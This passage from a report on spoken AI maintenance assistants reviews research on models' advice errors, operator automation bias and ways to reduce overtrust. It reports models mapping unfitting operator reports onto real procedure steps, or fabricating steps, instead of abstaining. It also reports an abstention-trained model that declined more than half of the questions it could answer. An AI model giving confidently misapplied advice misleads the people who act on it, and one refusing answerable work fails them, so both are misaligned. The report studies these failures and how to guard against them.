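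Retrieval doesn't reliably find the newer version either. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a rule changes from "30 days" to "60 days", a search that compares meanings treats the two versions as almost identical. It cites an earlier system that tracks document versions and answered 90% of test questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Removing superseded pages from the searchable collection would be simpler, provided no older machine still needs them.

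An assistant can also retrieve a current document that is about something else and still report its contents faithfully. *FactoryLLM* (2026) tested three models on 30 questions about the manuals for a mobile robot and its planning software. On scales from 0 to 1, the answers scored 0.88 to 0.95 for sticking to the retrieved passages, but the passages scored only 0.46 to 0.51 for how precisely they matched the question.

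### A reasonable diagnosis that proves false

Advice can be wrong even when there is no mistake in the documents or the model. Suppose a worn seal that lets air into the product causes 80% of the foaming on this filler, and running the line too fast causes the other 20%. An assistant that always recommends a new seal is giving the best advice it can from the symptom alone, but it is wrong one time in five.

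Now suppose it first asks, "Does it foam only at full speed?" Say that the answer is yes in 90% of the cases where speed is to blame, but in only 10% of the cases with a worn seal. Out of 100 foaming fillers:

| Answer | Worn seal | Line too fast | Best advice | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, only at full speed | 8 | 18 | Slow the line | 8 |
| No, at any speed | 72 | 2 | Replace the seal | 2 |

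The assistant is now wrong in 10 cases out of 100 instead of 20. One question has halved the errors.

But a question only helps if its answer can change the advice. A worn seal starts out four times as likely as excessive speed, so the answer must be more than four times as likely with excessive speed as with a worn seal. In this example, a yes is nine times as likely. If operators answered yes in 70% of excessive-speed cases and 30% of worn-seal cases, a worn seal would still be the more likely cause after a yes, by 24 cases to 14. The assistant would recommend a new seal whatever the operator said, and it would still be wrong one time in five.

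*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a troubleshooting system designed around questions of this sort. Its running example is a water pump that sometimes fails to start but runs normally once started. The cause could be a faulty pressure switch or a worn starting capacitor (the part that helps the motor begin to turn). The system asks whether the motor is silent or hums when it fails to start. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which makes the switch a less likely cause but doesn't prove that the capacitor is at fault. If the user doesn't know, the system leaves its estimates unchanged. It also treats the user's theory as another possible cause to test, not as evidence. That would be useful with an experienced operator who opens with "it'll be the seal again".

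*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that long diagnoses remained difficult for the models it tested. Each model received a complete fault tree, which is a diagram showing which failures can cause which symptoms, and questioned a simulated user to find every fault. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 53.76% of cases. These cases were harder than diagnosing a foaming filler because most involved at least three faults, and the user gave vague answers and corrected an earlier statement.

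A plant could also train a model on its own faults, but the model may partly learn what the questions look like, which is a problem because operators often word the same question differently. In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, Damarla and Zhu (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions about which sensor readings go with which machine failures. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 88%, but was only 41% to 43% on altered versions of the test, with changes such as reworded questions and shuffled options.

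### DiagFlowBench: when the report doesn't fit the procedure

DiagFlowBench is the most direct test of forced mapping. Gil de Avalle and colleagues took 50 flowcharts from one consumer manufacturer's maintenance documents, on subjects such as drifting conveyor belts and inspection camera calibration. The flowcharts had 7 to 60 boxes, with an average of 31. The team disguised the company's details and turned the flowcharts into 1,676 written conversations.

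They treat a flowchart as a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a step, and each arrow carries an observation that permits the operator to move on to the step at its tip. A fragment for the filler (again invented) might be:

- Step: "Is the nozzle below the surface of the liquid?"
- Permitted observation "yes", which leads to "Check the line speed"
- Permitted observation "no", which leads to "Lower the nozzle"

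If the operator says "it's well under", that means "yes", and the right reply is "check the line speed". If the operator says "the nozzle's cracked", that is an off-procedure report: neither arrow fits, and no step in the flowchart is a correct answer. The assistant should then abstain, which means declining to advise and either asking for clarification or passing the question to a person.

The paper writes the flowchart as G = (V, E), where V is the set of steps and E the set of arrows. If the assistant answers an off-procedure report by naming a step *a*, the definitions are:

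- Fabrication: *a* is not in V.
- Forced mapping: *a* is in V, but the operator's report matches no arrow leading to *a*.
- Correct abstention: the assistant names no step at all.

Half of the conversations stay within the procedure. The other half are copies with off-procedure reports inserted, 1,654 in all, or about two per conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the operator's lines, and human reviewers removed unnatural ones. The ten models received the entire flowchart and an instruction to name one next step, or no step if the observation matched nothing in the flowchart. A smaller Anthropic model classified the replies to off-procedure reports, and it agreed with human judges almost as well as they agreed with each other.

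| Model | Right next step, ordinary reports | Fabrication | Forced mapping | Correct abstention | Right next step just after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 81.3% | 4.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70.3% | 4.1% | 22.1% | 73.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 2.4% | 25.6% | 72.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.6% | 5.3% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 4.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 65.7% | 6.2% |
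| Qwen3 235B | 73.7% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 75.4% | 5.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.2% | 2.2% | 43.1% | 54.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 39.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.1% | 5.1% | 67.4% | 27.4% | 1.9% |

The three middle columns are shares of off-procedure reports, not of all advice. If one report in ten were off-procedure, forced mapping would occur in about 1.6% to 6.7% of replies at these rates. Nobody knows the real proportion of such reports, and it surely varies from plant to plant.

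Fabrication was rare in every model, but a low fabrication rate did not mean a low rate of forced mapping. GPT-OSS 120B fabricated least and still misapplied a real step in 43.1% of cases. Larger and newer models were not consistently better, as Llama 3.3 70B did better than both of its Llama 4 successors.

The rate of forced mapping depended heavily on what the operator reported. Averaged over the ten models, it was about 47% when the operator mentioned a symptom the flowchart had no branch for, such as a new scoring mark on a guide rail, 32% for a specific undocumented fault, such as a cracked part, and only 7% for an unrelated question, such as where to find a safety document. Gil de Avalle and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, because the reports that most resembled the flowchart's text produced the most forced mapping. That is plausible, but a new symptom is also more relevant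 to the diagnosis than the location of a document, so resemblance may not be the whole explanation.

Some forced mapping is probably harmless. In one example, the operator says "I checked" before mentioning the scoring mark. A human colleague might well reply, "Make a note of it and carry on with the next step."

After a fabrication or a forced mapping, the models named the right step for the operator's next ordinary report only 1.0% to 9.1% of the time (last column of the table). These low rates may be partly a product of the test, because the operator's lines follow a fixed script and never include a correction such as "that's not what I asked". If the assistant moves on a step too early and the script then returns to where it was, the assistant may stay one step ahead and get the next reply wrong as well. A real operator might correct the assistant, or might follow it down the wrong branch.

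The benchmark has other limits. The conversations are synthetic, written and in English, so they leave out all the problems that speech can cause. All the flowcharts come from one manufacturer. The models were given the whole procedure, whereas a real assistant usually has to find it first. None of the ten models tested is among the leading models of 2026.

### Do newer models recognise what they don't know?

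Newer models answer industrial questions more accurately. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 43,282 questions from seven industries, without giving them any documents. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol scored highest, at 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for GPT-5. But every question had an answer, so the scores don't show whether a model would detect that an answer was missing.

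The best evidence on that comes from a video game. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft items newer than the documents they could search. When asked about copper horse armour, a Qwen model replied that no such item existed, that it therefore gave no protection, and that the player might mean golden armour. The factory equivalent is an operator who asks about the new caps and is told that the plant has no such caps.

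On average, the models correctly admitted that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without documents and 56.4% of the time after one search. Letting them search again lowered the figure to 46.4% and barely improved accuracy on the questions that did have answers. The figure may have dropped because the second search turned up passages that looked relevant enough to answer from. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often it correctly admitted that it lacked the answer.

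*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested more recent products, eight ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, one ChatGPT model never abstained and another did so 63.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, a perfect model would have gone from never abstaining to always abstaining, but the actual increases were between 1.5 and 11.1 percentage points. The models differed greatly in how often they answered, but the presence of a right answer made little difference. A plant that chose the most cautious model would get many more refusals, but they would be only slightly better targeted.

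Neither test involves a machine fault, and answering an Arctic multiple-choice question is very different from dealing with a foaming filler. Still, they give no reason to assume that newer models no longer have the problem in DiagFlowBench.

### Is an assistant safe if it uses only approved documents?

An assistant that can only repeat approved documents can be relied on for safe advice only if the documents are right and current, they cover the operator's case, and the assistant can detect when they don't. A plant manager who argues that approving every document makes the advice safe is assuming all three. The argument is appealing because it seems to turn a new problem into the familiar one of keeping the manuals in order.

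The Delft instructions and the tests with outdated guidance are reasons to doubt that the documents are current. Approval by anyone shows at most that a page was correct when they signed it. A plant can do a lot to keep its documents current, but this takes work every time someone modifies a machine.

Making the documents cover every case is harder. *Plant Memory* (2026) observes that maintenance systems typically record which parts a repair used and what they cost, but rarely why the equipment failed or what fixed it. Where that information exists, it may be in a 40-character note. Few plants could therefore work out a figure like the 80% for worn seals from their own records.

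Bosch has measured some of the gaps. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typed chatbot that answers maintenance questions on a Bosch production line. Its dashboard logs questions for which the chatbot finds no relevant past fault, and lists stations whose records nobody has loaded yet. Three stations had about 70 such questions each. These logs seem a sensible way to decide which documents to write next, although they can't include gaps the chatbot failed to detect.

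The premise that the assistant notices such gaps is the weakest of the three. Even when given the complete procedure, the best model in DiagFlowBench failed to abstain on 18.7% of off-procedure reports.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that restricting an assistant to the documents probably reduces fabrication. DiagFlowBench is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Gil de Avalle and colleagues didn't test the same models without the flowcharts, so we can't tell how much the flowcharts reduced fabrication. DeclineCraft did compare models with and without documents, and found that documents raised both correct abstention and accuracy, but it didn't restrict the models to the documents.

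The Bosch chatbot also shows how useful a document-based assistant can be. An older system ranked the right document first for 16 of 26 test questions. The new one, which compares the station, component, error code and symptoms with those in past records, did so for 25. Over eight months it gave 10,664 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of them, or 3.75%, were wrong. The true number may be higher, because the experts checked only the 529 answers that users had flagged. Someone who replaced a good seal and then fixed the foam another way might never have flagged the answer.

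So the argument supports only the claim that approved documents make one kind of error rarer. They can also make the remaining errors harder to catch, because a misapplied step still comes with a genuine source.

### Instructions to abstain and separate checks

The easiest remedy is to tell the assistant to abstain when the report doesn't fit. The DiagFlowBench prompt already did so, but as one rule among several. Gil de Avalle and colleagues rewrote it to make the choice between naming a step and abstaining the main task, and tested it on the three models that had abstained best. Forced mapping fell by 6.7 to 14.2 percentage points, to between 9.0% and 11.6%. That is a large improvement for a few lines of text, and worth trying at any plant. However, the models still misapplied a step to about one off-procedure report in ten, and the test didn't show whether the new prompt also made them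 abstain on ordinary reports.

Models trained to abstain risk doing so too often. In DeclineCraft, such training raised one small model's correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered from the documents. Operators would soon stop asking an assistant that declined more than half of the questions it could answer.

A plant could also restrict the assistant to choosing from a fixed list of steps. The assistant then cannot invent a step, but unless the list includes "none of these", it has to match every off-procedure report to a listed step that doesn't fit.

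Gil de Avalle and colleagues recommend a separate check that the suggested step fits what the operator reported. Software would keep track of the operator's current step and look up the observations permitted there. A checker would then test whether the operator's words match the observation that leads to the suggested step. If the operator said "the nozzle's cracked" when the only permitted observations were "yes" and "no" to questions about the nozzle's height, the checker would block the advice. Checking only that the step exists in the manual wouldn't catch this error, because a misapplied step is still in the manual. They argue that the checker shouldn't just be another language model, since the same similarity in wording could mislead it too.

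Checking an assistant's advice in real time is sensible but largely untested. Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim (2026) reviewed the field in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* and concluded that most approaches don't address it adequately. They propose a separate verification module, but only as a concept.

A check would also block some good advice. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports are off-procedure and the assistant misapplies a step to 16 of them. A check that catches 80% of these stops about 13. If it also wrongly blocks 5% of the replies to the other 900 reports, 45 operators have to find a colleague unnecessarily. The check is worthwhile if the wrong step could damage the filler, but not if it would only waste two minutes. The software also has to track which step the operator has reached. Experienced operators skip steps without mentioning it, and the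 software would then compare a good report with the wrong arrows.

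## When operators trust the assistant too much or too little

Wrong advice about the foaming filler does no harm until somebody acts on it. The operator can ignore it, test it on the machine or ask a colleague first. However, an operator who ignores every answer ignores the correct ones too, and the line may stay down because the operator didn't use a correct remedy for code 33.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, follows earlier automation research in distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action. The two often go together, but an operator can distrust the assistant and still follow its advice on a night shift because nobody else is there to ask. A plant can measure trust with a survey, but it needs a record of what operators did to measure reliance.

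Operators overtrust the assistant when they rely on it more than its accuracy on that kind of question warrants, and undertrust it when they rely on it less than its accuracy warrants. The kind of question matters because an assistant might be right 99% of the time about what an error code means but only 80% of the time about why a filler is foaming. An operator who has sensibly stopped checking its answers about error codes may also stop checking its diagnoses.

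Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. It can lead to a commission error, which is following wrong advice, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. Complacency means not monitoring or checking the system enough. Complacent operators are more likely to follow wrong advice, but people also follow it after checking, as the experiments below show.

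Undertrust can lead to disuse, when people stop using a system that could help them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, name false alarms as a common cause and say they often occur because designers don't account for how rare the real problem is. The hypothetical safety check in the previous section, which blocked 45 good replies to stop 13 bad ones, could easily lead to disuse.

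### Two measures of reliance

A plant needs two figures to tell overtrust from undertrust:

- Share of wrong answers accepted = wrong answers acted on / all wrong answers
- Share of right answers rejected = right answers not acted on / all right answers

An operator's acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether they trust the assistant too much or too little. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and an operator accepts 95% of its answers, chosen at random. About 95% of the wrong answers will get through. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several definitions of excessive reliance that researchers use, and one is an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy. This operator doesn't meet that definition, because the two rates are equal.

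The share of wrong answers accepted doesn't measure harm by itself either, because it leaves out how many wrong answers there are. Here are two invented assistants, each answering 1,000 questions:

| | Older assistant | Newer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 (5%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 80% | 98% |
| Wrong actions | 40 | about 20 |
| Share of right answers rejected | 10% | 3% |
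| Good advice lost | 95 | about 29 |

Operators now catch one wrong answer in fifty, down from one in five, but wrong actions have halved because the newer assistant gives fewer wrong answers. Even if operators accepted every wrong answer it gave, there would be only 20 wrong actions. So a fall in vigilance alone is a poor reason to keep a less accurate assistant.

The comparison assumes that operators ask the same number of questions and that the mistakes are equally serious. If operators liked the newer assistant enough to ask it three times as many questions, they would take about 59 wrong actions. Whether that is worse depends on what they would have done without asking, since guesses can be wrong too. The remaining errors may also be more expensive. One spoiled batch could easily cost more than 20 unnecessary resets.

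### Will the operator catch the mistake?

Operators can be relied on to catch an assistant's errors only if they can recognise a wrong answer, have the means and time to check it, and do check it. The common defence that errors will do little harm because the operator makes the final decision assumes all three. If each condition held 80% of the time when the ones before it did, operators would catch only about 51% of wrong answers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

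Say the assistant recommends a new seal for the filler, but the real cause is that the line is running too fast for this product. An expert who knows that the product foams at high speed will probably doubt the advice. The expert can easily check by slowing the line for a minute, and can leave the seal alone if the foam subsides.

A novice has the same controls and the same minute to spare, but doesn't know that slowing the line would test anything, and a worn seal sounds like a plausible cause of foam. The novice may also lack permission to change the speed, and on a night shift there may be nobody nearby to ask. The defence is therefore weakest for beginners, who were expected by participants in the Delft trials to gain most from the assistant.

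Expertise doesn't always help, though. If an expert says "it'll be the seal again" and the assistant treats the remark as evidence, its answer of "replace the seal" may only repeat the expert's guess, even though it seems like a second opinion. It's also hard for an expert to spot outdated advice that matches an old habit, such as a setting for nozzles that the plant replaced last month.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a 2001 experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice on an aircraft, some with the help of a computer aid. Accurate advice improved their decisions considerably, but pilots given inaccurate advice did worse than those who had no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

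An answer is harder to check when the operator hears it and can't see its source. On a screen, the operator can reread a step, compare a part number with the label on the machine, or notice that the instruction dates from 2004. The operator has to remember a spoken answer while checking it. If the assistant doesn't give a source, the operator may also not know whether the answer came from the manual, a colleague's report or the model's general training.

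*I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a study of a touch-and-sound map, cites earlier work in which blind and low-vision people, when they believed a recognition system was right, were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones. To check a spoken answer, they tried the system on something they already knew, used another sense, asked a sighted person or turned to a second device. A sighted operator can check more easily by looking at the filler, and spoken answers leave their eyes free to do so. But they can't tell by looking that the manual gives a different torque for a bolt than the assistant did.

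### What people do when a diagnosis is wrong

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the most relevant experiments on whether people check a computer's diagnosis. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which could develop faults such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. A computer aid raised the alarm and displayed a diagnosis. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs before sending a repair order. They had hours of training, and the experimenters warned them that the aid could fail.

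The aid wasn't a language model, and its advice appeared on a screen. But as in the foaming filler case, someone with several things to do gets a definite diagnosis of a machine fault and has to decide whether to check it.

| Experiment | Experience with the aid | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 2008 | Some participants had seen it fail in training | 21% |
| Second study, 2008 | Half had seen it miss alarms in training | 74% |
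| 2012, experiment 1 | Its diagnoses had all been right | 43% |
| 2012, experiment 2 | Its diagnoses had all been right | 20% |
| 2012, experiment 2 | It had given one wrong diagnosis earlier | 5% |

Manzey and his co-authors later wrote that the people in the first study who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally not checked it properly. Participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to skip the checks.

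*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing an aid's failures helps people catch later ones. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults to about half of the 23 participants. The others were only warned that such failures could happen. When the aid first missed a fault in the test itself, 80% of those who had only been warned overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. After that first real failure, the share of the warning-only group who overlooked the next missed fault fell to 22%, while the other group's stayed at 18%.

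At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the participants followed it, with no difference between the groups. They had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but this did not lead them to check its diagnoses of the faults it found. The participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, while those who followed it had looked at 49%. Similarly, an operator who has learned to listen for misheard fault codes may still accept a repair step that doesn't fit the fault when the assistant has recognized the code correctly.

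In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The others had an aid that gave a diagnosis only, a diagnosis with a list of actions, or a diagnosis followed by automatic action once the student confirmed it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Six students followed it in the diagnosis-only group, seven in the group with a list of actions and five in the group with automatic action, so automating more of the work had no clear effect on this error. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

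Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a computer log would show that they had checked. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, whereas those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A plant could therefore require operators to check the assistant's advice, find the check in the log every time and still have operators following bad advice.

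The aid was still useful. Students who had it got nearly 100% of the ordinary faults right, compared with an average of 91% for the group without it. With the trap included, the figures are about 98% and 91%. At these rates, the aid would have to be wrong on roughly one fault in five before students did better without it, and they would presumably have grown suspicious long before then.

The second experiment used 88 new students and only the most automatic aid. Half of the students saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave everyone 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed that wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. These numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

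After the wrong diagnosis at the start, the students' stated trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high even then, a lasting benefit that a trust survey would not have shown. They looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but when the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked for the readings, four couldn't report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower.

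The error rates range from 5% to 74%, so none of them is a good estimate for a factory. The participants were students who had used the system for a few hours. Factory operators know their machines far better, but they may also become careless over months of use.

### Reliance on language models

Recent experiments suggest that people have similar trouble telling right from wrong advice when it comes from current AI systems. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the overall advice, while others also saw it broken down by type of input, with an explanation in words. The study reports the share of right advice that people followed and the share of wrong advice that they overrode, which convert directly into the two measures above:

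| | Overall advice only | With breakdown and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Right advice rejected | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Appropriate reliance overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The overall score improved because people accepted more of the right advice. The study found no detectable change in how well they rejected wrong advice, though they may have got slightly worse. If these estimates are right, the richer display would prevent 72 mistaken rejections per 1,000 pieces of advice and add 21 mistaken acceptances. That is an improvement if both mistakes are equally harmful, but not if accepting wrong advice is more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting right advice, as it could well be when deciding whether to release a batch.

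Across the experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. A manager who sees operators rejecting the assistant's advice therefore can't assume that they are catching its errors.

To learn from bad advice, people need to find out that it was bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared assistants with helpful, mixed and unhelpful records. When people received feedback after each conversation, they adjusted their reliance to the assistant's record. Without feedback, all three assistants swayed people, and repeated exposure made no systematic difference. People noticed that the helpful assistant was wrong less often than the others, but this wasn't enough to make them rely on the others less.

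Operators get some of this feedback in the normal course of their work. If an operator changes the seal and the filler still foams, the advice was evidently wrong or incomplete. Process decisions are harder to learn from, because a laboratory may reject a batch a day later, on another shift, and nobody may connect the rejection with a spoken suggestion to run the line faster. The feedback can also mislead. If the foam was about to subside anyway, a reset that did nothing will seem to have worked.

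In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people relied too much on a chatbot even though they could also search the web. A warm conversational style made them more likely to agree with it when it was wrong, which is a reason to be wary of giving a factory assistant a particularly friendly voice. Consulting additional AI sources was correlated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not. The correlation does not show that the additional sources caused the improvement, and a second assistant that searched the same outdated manuals could repeat the first one's mistake.

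The industrial evidence is more encouraging about people's caution, but less direct. Figliè and his co-authors had 134 industrial decision-makers complete three tasks using either a conversational assistant or a dashboard of charts. The assistant reduced mental effort and saved time on the easier tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks grew more complex. Neither tool was consistently more accurate. Participants did not prefer the assistant as the sole basis for later decisions, which suggests some caution. However, the study measured how willing they said they were to rely on it, and an operator with a stopped line may behave differently.

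An earlier study by the same team, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), found that conversation made information easier to reach, while the dashboard remained useful for getting an overview and verifying answers. The study had only 20 participants, 18 with a background in computer science, so it is weak evidence about operators. Still, it seems sensible to let factory operators ask questions by voice and check the answers on a screen.

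Nobody appears to have published an experiment that counts operators' wrong actions when they use a voice assistant on a running production line. Researchers may well be close to one, since Damarla and Zhu mention a voice-and-image assistant that another team built in 2026 to guide assembly-line operators. The experiments above also don't compare spoken advice with the same advice shown on a screen. It is reasonable to infer that speech increases overtrust, because spoken answers are hard to check, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in a factory.

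### What factory staff wanted in 2024

Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*, asked four managers and five operators at a detergent factory to try an assistant that drew its answers from manuals and fault reports. Participants could type or speak. They asked it about production problems and standard procedures, wrote a report on a recent fault, had the assistant check it for inconsistencies, and uploaded new documents. The researchers then asked the participants what they thought of the assistant.

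Participants liked having information at hand and found the system quick and easy to use, but one operator said it was "faster and easier" to ask an expert colleague working nearby. Another thought operators might benefit more from traditional ways of looking things up. Both views are sensible, though they come from only two people. A colleague can walk over to the filler, ask a question the operator hadn't thought of, and admit to not knowing the answer.

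The research team replied that they had designed the assistant for times when no expert is present or the expert doesn't remember the answer. On this factory's night shift, one operator ran each line. That is a good reason to have an assistant, but it also means operators would depend on it most when they had the fewest people to check its answers with.

People don't always prefer a human expert. Participants in *Hey Dashboard!* (2025) used a voice assistant to learn how to read a dashboard. Many preferred speaking over using a mouse or keyboard, and they liked having to ask an expert less often. But learning a dashboard mostly involves routine questions, and users don't have to take equipment apart based on the answers.

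In the detergent factory, a manager worried that inadequate answers could put safety at risk. The company also considered a trial with operators on a running line too risky, so the study has no data on how they would have responded to wrong advice. The researchers separately tested several language models from 2023 and early 2024 on 20 questions about factory documents, and GPT-4 did best. One person scored the answers, and the test did not measure how much operators would rely on them.

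### Reducing overtrust

One manager in the detergent factory called the list of source documents "excellent", and another participant wanted to open the full documents. Visible sources let operators check the assistant's answers, but the evidence on whether they help is mixed. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers about a document. When people saw an explanation written by a language model, they accepted more answers and detected fewer errors than when they had only the document. When they saw relevant passages from the source, they accepted fewer answers and tended to reject too many.

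This suggests that a plant should show the passage itself and be careful with persuasive explanations of why it applies. Even a genuine passage can mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but also one in which citations that gave the answer little support increased trust. Misapplied steps come with this kind of citation. A screen should therefore show any condition on the advice, such as the type of nozzle, in large print. If there is no screen, the assistant can ask about the condition before it gives the remedy.

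Stated uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be the seal", can also change how much people rely on an answer. It helps only if the assistant expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than its right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000, and expresses doubt about 30 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. Then 24% of its doubtful answers are wrong, compared with about 2% of the others, so operators know which answers to check. If it expressed doubt about a fifth of its answers regardless of whether they were right, 5% would be wrong in both groups and the warning would be useless. The Arctic science test described earlier is a bad sign, because the models abstained only slightly more often when the right answer was missing.

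Another approach is to have operators answer before they see the advice. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) calls this a "cognitive forcing function", meaning a design that requires people to reason first. An operator who has already said "I think it's the speed" can compare that with the assistant's advice to "replace the seal". According to earlier work cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, such designs may reduce overreliance but require extra effort. In one experiment with online workers, cited in the map study, participants least liked the designs that reduced overreliance most.

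On the factory floor, this is probably worth the trouble for process decisions and expensive repairs, but not for looking up what code 33 means. It will help a novice less if they have no idea what is wrong. The system should also keep the operator's guess out of the language model's prompt, so that the model can't simply agree with it.

A short compulsory pause might work too. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with much the same life-support task, in which the most automatic aid gave people a fixed time to veto its actions. People with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than people whose aid left the actions to them. In the 2012 experiment, the most automatic aid acted as soon as students confirmed the diagnosis, and students using it spent less time on the diagnosis than those with the simplest aid. Manzey and colleagues warn that time pressure and practice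 make the earlier result hard to interpret, but a pause would be easy for a plant to try.

Training with deliberate errors is the best supported of these measures, because experiments have tested whether it stops people from following wrong diagnoses in a similar task. In the 2012 study, students who had received an early wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow a later one, and they didn't take significantly longer before ordering a repair. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) had concluded in a review of earlier studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The two findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without eliminating it, and two of the 44 trained students did still follow the wrong advice.

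The 2008 result with missed alarms shows that the errors in training should resemble those the assistant makes. For the filler, the assistant could mishear a code in one exercise, give an outdated nozzle setting in another, and respond to a cracked nozzle in a third by telling the operator to lower it. These exercises should be run in a simulator or on a stopped machine, and the trainer should reveal each error afterwards, because an operator who never finds out that the advice was wrong may learn the wrong repair.

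The effect lasted about two hours in the experiment, with no sign of fading, but nobody knows how long it would last in a factory. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. Operators with a second machine to watch may therefore need fewer duties during a difficult diagnosis as much as they need better training.

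### Whether operators lose their skills

Operators who stop diagnosing faults themselves may get worse at it, and so become less able to recognise bad advice. Over time, this would undermine the assumption that they can catch the assistant's mistakes. It could also cause problems for the plant when the network fails.

The first 2012 experiment tested for this by switching off the aid in the final 40-minute block. Students who had used an aid were no worse at diagnosing faults than at the start, and they were faster. Practice had improved their diagnostic skill about as much as it had for students who worked without an aid.

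In manual control, by contrast, students who had carried out the corrective actions themselves got better at keeping the oxygen level within its limits, while those whose aid had acted for them got slightly worse. The effect was weak but statistically significant. An earlier experiment, cited by Manzey and colleagues, also found that people took longer to make planning decisions after they lost an automated system, especially if the system had handled most of the task.

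On this evidence, a spoken assistant that leaves the repair to the operator threatens manual skills less than one that changes the machine settings itself. The result for diagnosis is also reassuring, but it comes from students who had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and who kept practising while using the aid, checking over 90% of the necessary readings. An operator who accepts the assistant's first answer gets much less practice. The experiment also lasted only a few hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that it may underestimate losses that build up over months or years.

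Novices face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. Someone who starts work with the assistant could clear a hundred foaming faults without learning that some products foam when the line runs too fast. But an assistant that asks "does it foam only at full speed?" and explains why the answer matters could teach that sooner than a busy colleague would. The outcome probably depends on whether the novice has to think about the fault before hearing the remedy. Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues called for long-term studies of how such tools affect operators' cognitive abilities. A plant could begin by having new operators clear a few simulated faults without the assistant every few months.

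## How a plant can test an assistant before and after release

Operators miss many of an assistant's mistakes, so a plant needs to know how often the assistant is wrong before anyone on the line relies on it. A test establishes only how well one version of the system answered a particular set of questions under particular conditions. An assistant that answered 95% of typed questions about the filling machine correctly in March may do worse on spoken questions, on questions about the label machine, or after the supplier updates the language model in April.

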